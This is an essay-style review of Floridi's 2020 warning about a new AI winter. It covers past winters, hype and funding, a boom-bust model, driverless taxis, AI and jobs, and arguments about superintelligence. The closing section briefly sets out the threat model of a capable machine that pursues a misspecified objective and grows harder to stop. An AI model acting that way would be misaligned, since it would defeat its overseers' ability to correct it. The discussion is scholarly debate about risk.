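# Luciano Floridi's warning that AI hype leads to a new AI winter

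## Earlier AI winters and the mood of early 2020

Luciano Floridi is an Italian philosopher of information who in early 2020 held posts at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. On 29 February 2020, the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published his three-page editor's letter, *AI and Its New Winter*, online. In it, he warned that a new artificial intelligence (AI) winter was coming. He blamed exaggerated hopes and fears, and asked people to treat AI as a normal technology.

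An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. In an AI summer, money, attention and expectations rise. Floridi defines a winter more mildly, but he relies on the usual precedents, one in the late 1970s and the other around 1990. The usual explanation for both is hype, meaning public claims, hopeful or fearful, that go beyond the evidence. The abundant hype of the late 2010s was a reason to expect another winter if hype had caused the earlier ones, but a much weaker reason if they had other causes.

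### The 1970s

The founders of AI promised a great deal. Herbert Simon, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, wrote in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organizations. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation. The standard account, given in IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, is that governments then stopped funding the research because they felt it was not living up to its hype.

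The research had run into trouble. Early programs worked largely by searching through possible steps, and the number of possibilities grows so fast with the size of a problem that a computer soon runs out of time. In the 1970s, complexity theory, the mathematics of how much work a problem takes, showed that many of the field's central problems were hard in this way. American funding for machine translation had already dried up after a scientific panel issued a damning report in 1966.

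In Britain, the setback came from a report by Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician. McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, recounts that the head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked Lighthill for a survey to help the council decide on requests for AI funding. Lighthill (1972) described the *Lighthill Report* as a lay person's view after two months of reading the literature. The council published it in 1973 with several replies, including one from Donald Michie, who ran the country's most important AI laboratory, at Edinburgh.

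As the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recalls, Lighthill did see real gains in factory automation and in the use of computers by psychologists and neurologists. He rejected the work that was supposed to join these two in a general science of machine intelligence, and he was especially hard on robotics. According to Menzies's *21st-Century AI* (2003), the report convinced the government to end support for AI research in nearly all British universities.

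It is doubtful that disappointment with hype drove that decision. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although his report was supposed to be independent. Agar also traces the criticism to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Menzies reprints an exchange that fits this reading. In a public debate, the Stanford AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out to Lighthill that physicists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an authority on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. By that standard, he could have cut AI even if researchers had made only modest promises. Their promises still did damage, because researchers who had presented narrow programs as steps towards general intelligence had no good answer when Lighthill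 questioned the connection.

In the United States, most of the money for AI research came from the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972. During the 1960s it funded large laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon and asked for little in return. In 1969, with the Vietnam War going badly, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from funding research without a direct military use. Congress repealed it a year later, but Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that the Pentagon kept the funding habits it had formed under the amendment. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, demanded milestones and deliverables, and complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". At the start of the 1970s, DARPA's computing office spent about 60 percent of its budget on basic research and 40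 percent on applied work. Under Heilmeier those proportions roughly reversed, while the total budget stayed flat.

This squeeze hurt some groups badly. DARPA cut speech research drastically after the research missed its targets, and moved money out of robotics after the Lighthill report prompted a Pentagon review. But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) also records that after the tightening began in 1969, the flow of money to the three big laboratories did not "cease or even diminish much". The main change was in the conditions of funding, in large part because of the politics of Vietnam.

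The historian Thomas Haigh goes further, arguing in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column in Communications of the ACM, that the 1970s were years of steady growth. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It had 1,241 members in 1973, when the Lighthill report came out, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, supposedly the depth of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English books through the decade. Membership measures interest, not funding, and Haigh grants that the elite laboratories may have suffered. He thinks their troubles came to be remembered as a winter for the whole field because the people who gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs came from those laboratories. He blames online summaries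 for entrenching the story and names Wikipedia's article on AI winters, which Floridi cites for his statement that AI has had several of them.

### Expert systems and the fall of the late 1980s

Nobody disputes that the later winter happened, though some disagree about its length. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs meant to reproduce the judgement of a specialist in one narrow field. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist and wrote down their knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A separate program, the inference engine, chained the rules together to reach an answer. The engineer then ran test cases, traced any wrong answer to the rule responsible, and returned to the specialist for a correction. Because the engine was separate from the rules, companies could sell it without them, as a "shell" to which customers added their own.

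XCON was the showpiece. It turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into lists of parts that fitted together. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Large firms set up AI groups, and start-ups sold shells, consulting and expensive workstations built to run Lisp, then the main AI programming language. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment in 1985 at about $1 billion.

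Governments joined in, largely out of fear of Japan. In October 1981 the Japanese Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year programme to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers with human-like intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the chief promoter of expert systems and a founder of three companies, campaigned to present this as a grave economic threat. DARPA responded in 1983 with its Strategic Computing programme, on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. Its goals included a driverless land vehicle for the Army and an electronic "associate" for fighter pilots. Federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to figures compiled by the National Research Council.

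The market collapsed for several reasons. Expert systems were brittle, giving unreliable answers at the edge of their rules. They also could not learn, so specialists, who were scarce and expensive, had to rewrite them whenever the facts changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other firms could afford. Customers had little use for shells that came without knowledge, because gathering that knowledge was the main cost. Senator adds that the task a system automated was often a small part of the job, as diagnosis is for a doctor. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun overtook specialized Lisp machines at far lower prices, and the Lisp machine industry collapsed.

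DARPA cut its AI funding later, and by less, than the word "winter" suggests. The agency gave up its land vehicle at the end of 1987. Strategic Computing received $132 million in 1988 and less than $100 million in 1990, and by 1993 it had disappeared from the budget. Funding fell partly because programs that worked in demonstrations failed on problems of realistic size. General budget cuts also contributed, as did a new enthusiasm inside DARPA for fast numerical computing, which absorbed much of the programme. DARPA still funded some AI research, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that in November 1988 it announced $33 million for work on neural networks, the ancestors of today's systems. Japan's project ended in the early 1990s without producing the thinking machines it had set out to build.

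Interest fell further than government funding did. Attendance at the main American AI conference peaked in the mid-1980s and was still far below that level in 2003. Haigh shows in his next column on the subject, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, that by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. He therefore describes a two-decade slump, whereas Wikipedia gives the dates as 1987 to 1993. He also notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose throughout the worst years.

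### Was hype the cause?

The best evidence for the view that it was comes from a warning given beforehand. In 1984, at the height of the boom, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott opened a panel at that same conference by describing "deep unease" among older researchers, who worried that excessive expectations would end in disaster. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion. In his worst case, within five years Strategic Computing would collapse as its vehicles failed to move, the Fifth Generation would come to nothing, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to escape the backlash. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He did not think it likely and hoped researchers could prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public, but much of it happened in roughly the time he had described.

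The other speakers disagreed about how the damage would happen. Mitch Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, thought that public fears of AI were as inflated as public hopes. Floridi made the same observation 36 years later. Roger Schank, also of Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried about big companies that had staffed their AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. When those groups failed to deliver, the companies' presidents would complain to the people around the Secretary of Defense, and the money would stop. In Schank's account, hype causes winters through what paying customers believe about a product, and alarming headlines hardly matter. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected government funding to continue.

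Hype alone cannot easily explain an AI winter. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and came to market at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, went through impressive prototypes, and reached customers through start-ups with university connections. Databases became standard in every large company, and Oracle grew into one of the world's most successful businesses. Haigh points out that computer sellers had always made futuristic promises, and that products in graphics, databases and scientific computing eventually met them. Expert systems were hyped too, but most customers could not keep them working at a reasonable cost. Their decline began with this problem, though hype helps to explain why the decline was so steep and why it damaged the reputation of the whole field.

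In his 2026 retrospective, Senator's first lesson is that researchers should be careful about their claims, but most of his history concerns technical limits and poor business models. He also distinguishes three ways a boom can end: disillusionment, a gradual decline to realistic use, or a transformation that justifies the excitement, as the internet's eventually did.

That range of outcomes is hard to reconcile with the idea of a hype cycle, which Floridi invokes by name. The consulting firm Gartner popularized a version in which every new technology climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rises slowly to a plateau of useful work. Menzies applied the curve to AI in 2003, placing the peak in the mid-1980s and the plateau in the new century. The curve fits the history of expert systems fairly well, but he drew it after the event, and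 its vertical axis is "visibility", with no units. Haigh's membership figures for the 1970s show no trough. With only one good case behind it, the pattern is little help in predicting when, or whether, the next drop will come.

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, doubts the whole idea of AI winters. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) draws on documents from earlier periods of hype and 25 interviews with AI specialists in Britain, most of them from the uncertain years 2017 to 2019. Galanos objects that AI is a bundle of techniques that go on developing when trust and money are low, and that the metaphor implies a return that nothing guarantees. On this account, hype moves from one social group to another instead of dying away. Specialists said that hype could harm their research by raising expectations they could not meet, and many admitted to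 exaggerating somewhat to win grants. If so, the way governments and investors allocate funding produces some of the hype that people later blame for the loss of that funding. The sample is small and limited to Britain, but the admissions carry some weight because they reflect badly on the researchers who made them.

### Talk of a new winter, 2018 to 2020

People had predicted another AI winter before 2020. In *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, Hendler (2008) asked whether one was coming and concluded that it was not, provided the field took action. By Haigh's account, the previous winter had not yet ended when Hendler wrote.

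Talk of an AI winter revived after deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, brought a new AI summer in the 2010s. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the method, warned that overselling it risked another winter. On Christmas Day 2019 the AI researcher Eric Jang posted *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019) and remarked that much of the 1984 transcript could have come from his own time. The BBC took up the subject in January 2020, and Floridi cited its report in a footnote as a sign that even a broadcaster that had, in his view, contributed to the hype now had doubts. Tom Bewley was less sure about the comparison with seasons. He discussed the same worry at the turn of the decade in *Forget Summer and Winter. AI progress is more like a boat trip* and, as his title suggests, wanted a different metaphor.

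Floridi cites three web articles from 2019 for his claim that people were "talking about another predictable winter". Two appeared on Towards Data Science, a site where practitioners publish their own pieces: Thomas Nield's "Is deep learning already hitting its limitations? And is another AI winter coming?" and Sebastian Schuchmann's "Probability of an approaching AI winter". The third was Kathleen Walch's "Are we heading for another AI winter soon?" in *Forbes*. The articles are fair evidence of a mood, but two of the titles are questions and the other refers to a probability, whereas Floridi wrote of the winter as already on its way.

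## The argument of the 2020 letter, step by step

Floridi wrote the letter as a polemic, in four long paragraphs without numbered steps. Put in order, the argument is:

1. People have always hoped for, and feared, something that would do everything for them and do it better. AI looks like that thing.
2. Some people find speculation about it irresistible, so commentators compete to tell the tallest tale.
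3. In an AI summer, inflated expectations turn into a "mass distraction".
4. In the winter that follows, the backlash goes too far, and people throw out useful tools along with the illusions.
5. The world needs those tools, because big cities are getting harder to manage and problems such as global warming and migration demand more coordination.
6. Therefore people should treat AI as a normal technology, "neither as a miracle nor as a plague".

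The first premise is meant to explain why AI in particular goes through hype cycles. But Floridi dates the hope and fear to the expulsion from paradise, and something that never changes cannot explain why interest rose in one decade and fell in the next. At most, it explains why people exaggerate so easily whenever AI gets attention.

The distraction in the third premise draws attention away from AI's practical value, in medicine or security for example, and from the real risks, which Floridi calls "so much less fancy" than a machine takeover: everyday manipulation of people's choices, pressure on privacy, cyberconflict, and criminals' use of AI for money laundering and identity theft. He returned to the complaint in *Ultraintelligent Machines*, where he also accused the mass media of exploiting extraordinary claims for marketing.

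This harm occurs during the summer, whether or not a winter follows. Someone who expects no winter can therefore accept the third premise and still conclude that people should talk about AI more soberly. The conclusion depends much more on AI being neither a miracle nor a plague than on a winter following. Floridi defends this view of AI mainly by dismissing rival claims as myths.

### A mild winter

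Floridi defines a winter as the stage when technology, business and the media "cool down" and come to terms with what AI can and cannot do, rather than as a collapse in funding. Investments "become more discerning", and journalists move on to the next fad. Winter in this sense corrects hype. A post on the website of HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, similarly suggested that a new winter could make the debate more realistic.

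According to the fourth premise, however, a winter does harm. This fits poorly with the idea of winter as coming to terms with AI "without exaggeration", since people who had done that would not throw out tools that work. The most sensible reading is that a winter should sober people up but tends to go too far. Floridi hopes that people can learn from earlier winters and avoid the "yo-yo" between illusion and disillusion.

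Summaries tend to miss how mild Floridi's definition is. *Is an AI winter coming?*, an article in Monash University's online magazine, Monash Lens, credits him with the view that enthusiasm cools because of failed, overhyped projects and economic downturns. His definition mentions neither, and the letter contains no economics.

Floridi writes "Now that a new AI winter is coming", but he gives no date and does not say which investors would pull back or why. His opening argument is that seasonal metaphors are cyclical, so anyone who speaks of a past winter must expect another. This is a point about the metaphor and implies nothing about funding. The forecast is also very hard to prove wrong, because in almost any year some investors become more discerning about some part of AI.

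### From hype to winter

For hype to cause an AI winter, funders must believe it, notice that the results fall short, and then withdraw their money instead of settling for less. Floridi describes none of these steps. Many writers take the link from hype to winter for granted. Nerlich (2025), in *AI winter and AI bubble*, a blog post on the history of the two metaphors, states in passing that "hype leads to winter" and calls this the typical cycle.

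He also has a narrow idea of where exaggeration comes from. He calls the people responsible "Sophists in search of headlines" and says they should be ashamed and apologize. But exaggeration can be honest. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes four fallacies that mislead experts as well as the public:

- **Narrow success is a step towards general intelligence.** The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.
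- **What is hard for people is hard for machines.** Researchers at Google DeepMind called the board game Go one of the most challenging of domains. Gary Marcus replied that charades, which people find easy, was much harder for AI.
- **A program has the ability its label names.** In 1976 McDermott mocked researchers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed it understood. Mitchell finds the same mistake in the names of tests. After programs beat human scores on a "reading comprehension" dataset, headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading.
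- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Researchers who assume this expect to reproduce intelligence without a body.

If Mitchell is right, shaming the headline-seekers would leave much of the over-optimism in place, because many of the people responsible believe what they say. However, a forecast based on a fallacy can still come true. In 2021 Mitchell listed transformers, a type of neural network, among the approaches then raising hopes, and expected the cycle of springs and winters to continue. Transformers later powered ChatGPT and the boom that followed.

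Mitchell is more specific than Floridi about how a winter starts. She says enthusiasm and funding dry up when progress stalls. Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022), in *A Brief History of AI*, also blame overestimation combined with technical limits. Only the first two of their seven considerations for avoiding another winter are mainly about grand claims: that AI is becoming human, and that it will soon solve any important problem.

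The other five mostly concern the quality of the work and the vagueness of the term "AI". One report found that 40 percent of European start-ups claiming to use AI did not. A review of more than 400 studies that applied machine learning to chest images of COVID-19 patients found none fit for clinical use. Toosi and colleagues also worry about biased systems, about decisions that nobody can explain, and about the "AI effect", in which people stop calling a method AI once they understand it, so excitement about each achievement fades quickly. More modest publicity would not have made the chest-image programs work, so on this view an appeal for realism deals with only part of the problem.

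### A model of boom and bust

A mathematical model from 2026 produces busts with no outside shock. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, begin with a single technology and follow its supply *x*, the demand for it *y*, and investment in it *z*. A prime marks a rate of change:

*x′ = bz − dx*

*y′ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy*

*z′ = αxy − cz*

Investment adds to supply, which otherwise decays. Demand grows towards a ceiling *u*, the size of the market, and falls as supply satisfies it. The term *αxy* represents supply meeting demand, which draws in new investment. With the values that Roman and Bertolotti chose for the other parameters, the market settles into a steady state if *α* lies between 0.001 and 0.005. Above 0.005, it oscillates indefinitely. Investment rises, supply uses up the demand, investment falls, demand recovers, and the cycle starts again.

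The model then links several technologies in a network, so that demand for one enlarges the market for its neighbours. A second parameter, *σ*, sets the speed of this diffusion. With *α* held at 0.001, raising *σ* from 0.001 to 0.005 turned a steady market into chaotic booms and busts, which ended with demand falling to zero. Either heavy investment or fast diffusion can therefore cause a bust.

The paper supports Floridi less strongly than its title suggests. Its equations have no term for what people believe or promise. Demand falls in the model because buyers already have what they wanted, whereas in a winter caused by hype it would fall because they were disappointed. Roman and Bertolotti mention hype only when interpreting the results, as one reason why investment might be too high.

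They also did not fit the model to AI. They chose parameter values to illustrate typical behaviour, then compared the model's busts with 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are tradable digital certificates of ownership, between 2017 and 2021. The two are similar only in general shape. For language models, they could compare only a period of growth. They conclude that a new winter is "not inevitable" but "structurally plausible", which is much more cautious than Floridi's forecast.

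They recommend policies that slow investment and spread knowledge more widely. The second recommendation is in tension with their finding that fast diffusion can cause a bust. They answer that open standards can spread connections evenly, and that markets without a few dominant hubs can take more diffusion before they become unstable.

### Can an appeal for realism work?

Floridi asks people to stop exaggerating, but many of them gain from doing so. For *Beyond the hype* (2023), De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on or with AI and robots in healthcare, 18 of them scientists. The interviews ran from February 2020, the month the letter appeared, to August. Most interviewees warned against hype, but some said openly that it brought in money and helped their careers. One scientist called it a "marketing gimmick, a lot of the time" and admitted that it was the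 reason for much of their own funding.

Early-career researchers who were applying for large grants felt they had to promise an impact on society. They were also the most afraid that funding would collapse if the technology disappointed. Senior scientists with secure posts or funding were more openly sceptical. The sample is small and came through personal contacts, but the pattern matches what British AI specialists admitted to Galanos.

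A researcher who exaggerates may win a grant, while any later backlash hurts the whole field. Being modest alone would lose the researcher the grant and do almost nothing to prevent the backlash. Fear of a winter is therefore not enough to stop the hype, and an appeal to conscience works best on people who already have little to lose by being candid.

Hype also affects what gets funded. Most of the interviewees saw the greatest benefit in unglamorous uses such as diagnostics and the digital analysis of tissue samples, but thought governments and businesses preferred robots, which seemed "cooler". Floridi addresses his rebuke to the people making the claims, but an appeal for realism is more likely to work on these funders, because they lose money when they believe false promises. The questions he proposes at the end of the letter would also be more useful to them.

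### Floridi's questions, applied to driverless taxis

As a remedy, Floridi first asks whether an AI product will replace, diversify or complement the things people already use. The car replaced the carriage, the motorcycle diversified the bicycle, and the smartwatch complemented the ordinary watch. He then asks how far people will accept the product, noting that many are reluctant to wear glasses even when they need them. Last, he asks whether the skills, data, infrastructure and business models are in place. He says futurologists find such questions boring.

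Driverless cars are a good test of Floridi's warning because forecasts about them were so wrong. Mitchell quotes a 2016 article's forecast of 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and Elon Musk's 2019 promise of more than a million Teslas with full self-driving within a year. Neither came true. Yet by November 2026 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Anyone who dismissed the technology in 2020 because of the broken promises would have made the mistake that Floridi feared from a winter.

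Waymo's software replaces the driver inside the car, and the service diversifies a city's transport by giving passengers one more kind of taxi. Remote staff still complement the software by helping cars that run into trouble. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the service is "highly automated" but not autonomous.

On acceptance, half a million weekly rides show that many people are willing to ride in driverless cars. The safety figures also help. Waymo reports that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers across 270 million driverless miles, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) used a different measure and found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for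 human drivers. Reimer cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so results from earlier miles may not apply to its current cars. He also thinks that people expect robots to do better than humans, and that driverless cars must become "magnitudes safer" to spread.

Regulators also have to accept the cars, and good averages were not enough for them. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had driven into a construction closure six days earlier, and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, but the state called its freeway service an "imminent hazard". The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, which it had offered in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving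 cars*). It had also paused them in May after similar incidents, but its fixes did not stop the problem.

The answer to Floridi's last question therefore depends on the type of road. Waymo has the skills and data to run taxis on city streets, but its cars are not yet reliable around freeway roadworks. Its business model is harder to judge, because a taxi service can carry many passengers and still lose money, and remote staff add to its costs.

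These questions lead to a more useful answer than "driverless cars have arrived" or "driverless cars were hype". They work well for a taxi, which serves one purpose, but are harder to apply to a general chatbot, which may replace one tool and complement another for the same person. They also cover only one product at a time, so an investor cannot use them to judge whether spending on AI as a whole has gone too far.

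### "Normal technology" in 2020 and 2025

Floridi's phrase is now better known from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). Like Floridi, they reject both utopian and dystopian visions of AI. They present the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a recommendation about how to treat AI, whereas Floridi uses it mainly as a recommendation.

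Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They also give a reason to expect slow change. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, their early adoption, and the later adaptation of habits and institutions. Language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product. Individuals who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters, and a world of extremely personalized software would be the adaptation. Each stage takes time, and Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products".

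If products and habits lag behind methods, people can be disappointed with a working technology only because they expected its effects too soon. Floridi's argument lacks this explanation, which also gives funders a reason to wait instead of withdrawing.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies, and from this continuity that it is normal, although effects that start gradually could later become sudden. The objection is fair as far as it goes. It applies more strongly to Floridi, because he gives no account of the pace of change for a critic to examine.

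A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new work, credited Narayanan and Kapoor with coining the label. Floridi had used the words five years earlier, but that isn't evidence that he influenced them, since they could easily have combined two plain English words independently.

### Who took up the letter

Readers mostly repeated the letter's opening. In September 2020 Complexity Digest, a newsletter on complex systems, reposted only Floridi's first paragraph. His most widely repeated remark is that winter will return and "you better be ready". An article in Monash Lens repeats it almost word for word, although its writer expected no winter soon.

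Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) also cite the letter for the statement that winter may return, in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning*, a mathematical paper on correcting the mistakes of AI systems. Unlike the letter, they argue that a new winter will come because AI systems will always make some errors, unless engineers can correct these quickly without retraining the whole system. They propose small add-on programs that recognize when an error is likely and substitute a better output.

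Gorban and colleagues also observe that earlier AI winters led to new peaks of hype rather than to the plateau in Gartner's hype cycle. In 2021 they placed data-driven AI on its way down into the trough and generative AI still climbing towards its peak. Five years later, Roman and Bertolotti wrote about a new AI winter and cited Hendler's 2008 warning but not Floridi's.

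## The claims Floridi called myths, and what happened to them

Floridi accuses commentators of spreading four myths: that AI would save or ruin the world, that law would always come too late to govern it, that nobody could ever explain how it works, and that no shared ethical framework was possible. He answers each in a few lines, often citing his own papers.

### Agency without intelligence

In the hopeful version of the first myth, AI solves everything. In the fearful version, a superintelligence destroys millions of jobs, replaces doctors, researchers and taxi drivers, and ends up keeping human beings as "pets at best". Floridi's reply in the letter is mostly a moral complaint that people who talk this way treat war, famine and global warming as negligible. Even if they do, that isn't evidence about AI. He thinks both versions are false because of a theory he calls agency without intelligence,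 which comes from his other work.

*What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi, 2019) starts from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which set the goal of making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Floridi points out that behaving this way does not imply that the machine is intelligent. A dishwasher may clean dishes better than he does, but it cleans them differently and needs no intelligence to do so. He therefore treats AI as "smart agency on tap", a supply of successful action for tasks that would take intelligence if a person did them.

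On this view, better performance is not a sign of growing intelligence. Floridi developed the point in a 2016 essay for *Aeon* and again in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022). In the latter, he writes that current and foreseeable machines have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding zeros only gives zero. He accepts that superintelligence is logically possible, but only in the sense that inheriting $10 million from an unknown relative is possible. He also warns against extrapolating from rapid growth, because it can level off.

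OpenAI presented GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, a few months after the letter appeared. In a 2020 paper, Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti examined how it handled questions of mathematics, meaning and ethics. They concluded that OpenAI had not designed it to pass such tests, and that seeing it as the beginning of general AI was "uninformed science fiction". After ChatGPT, Floridi (2023) granted in the magazine *Letras Libres* that language models process text with extraordinary success, often indistinguishably from people, but he still held that they neither reason nor understand. He repeated this view in September 2026 in *Luciano Floridi*, an interview with ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian scholars in North America. His examples of what machines do "without understanding anything whatsoever" now included diagnosis, checking legal documents and advanced mathematics.

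No feat by a machine would count against the theory, so the list of tasks can grow without changing it. The theory is a coherent view of what machines are, but it is of little use for predicting what they will be able to do. Floridi's zeros measure understanding, but forecasts of mass unemployment or catastrophe depend on performance, which has risen fast.

In his 2019 paper, Floridi comes closer to forecasting how well AI will perform. He distinguishes games such as chess, whose rules define every legal move, from games such as football, whose rules only shape something people already do. He expected AI to generate its own training data and become the best player wherever people can turn a task into a game like chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, had done this in chess itself by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours.

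Formal mathematics resembles chess in this respect, because a computer program can check whether each step of a proof is legal. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 therefore fits his forecast rather well. It fits less well with the letter, which says that only tellers of tall tales expected AI to replace researchers, among others. One proof does not show that AI will replace researchers, but it makes it reasonable to ask whether it could.

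### Jobs

Floridi thinks events have refuted the predictions of mass job loss. He told ISSNAF that such warnings have an "abysmal record", and that those who announced the imminent end of work owe the public an apology. His example is Amazon, which cut about 30,000 office jobs. The company first cited AI as a central reason, then said it was not the reason for most of the cuts. He thinks AI changes the kind of work people do more than the amount, and that the risk of unemployment comes largely from a mismatch between the skills employers want and the skills people have.

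The strongest evidence against Floridi concerns people whom employers never hired, so explaining layoffs does not rebut it. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. The report estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, or about 4.5 percent fewer, than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, but in the broader economy it hardly changed.

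The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose in the same period, and companies were shedding staff they had hired during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) partly separate these causes in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using monthly records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. They allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm and found that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other occupations. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of helping people with them, and the pattern remained when they left out technology firms.

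New graduates in computer science have had an especially hard time. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports data suggesting that generative AI has made their job market as tough as a major recession would. Floridi could call this a mismatch too, since the skills in demand have changed, but if AI changed them, the mismatch is one way AI leaves people without jobs.

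Other figures are more reassuring. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that openings rose in October 2026 by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both among the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI. Layoffs stayed near historic lows, but the hiring rate did not rise.

Floridi was right that the end of work was not imminent. But the letter also lists as a myth the much weaker claim that AI would destroy "millions of jobs". That claim is already close to true in the United States if AI caused most of the shortfall there. Nobody has yet shown that it did, although the payroll study makes it hard to believe that AI played no part.

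### Does danger require understanding?

Floridi mentions job loss and a superintelligence dominating humans in the same sentence, but they need separate answers. In *Ultraintelligent Machines*, he concedes that people would be in deep trouble if an ultraintelligence appeared. He denies only that anything in computer science gives a reason to expect one.

The argument Floridi is answering goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Each step depends only on what the machines can do, so a program that finds a better way to build programs will produce a better one even if it doesn't understand what it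 is doing.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, makes this reply explicitly in *Human Compatible* (2019), one of the books that Floridi blames for popularizing the fear. Russell argues that a machine's competence matters, not its consciousness. He worries about a machine that pursues its objective very effectively when the people who wrote the objective left out something they cared about. Such a machine can do harm without malice or insight, and it becomes harder to stop as it becomes more capable.

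Floridi himself accepts the premise that Russell needs. In remarks from 2018, published in the design magazine Domus as *Luciano Floridi*, he said that if today's problems came from intelligent machines, "I would sleep very soundly". He said they came instead from machines that are not intelligent but act in people's place, and do so better than people can. He concludes that because a system that understands nothing cannot answer for what it does, the people who design, buy and deploy it must. That settles whom to blame after an accident, but not whether those people will be able to prevent one.

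Floridi could argue that machines without understanding will always fail outside settings prepared for them. He comes close to this when he tells ISSNAF that people are digitizing the world to fit AI instead of making AI intelligent enough to fit the world. A machine that depends on a prepared world would have trouble taking it over. But this is a claim about the limits of AI's performance, and his own growing list of what AI can do counts against it.

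None of this makes a catastrophe likely. Anyone who predicts one still has to show that machines will become capable enough, and that people will fail to notice or correct a harmful objective in time. Floridi can reasonably ask for evidence of both. But he can't settle the debate by saying that machines understand nothing, because his opponents can agree with that without changing their prediction.

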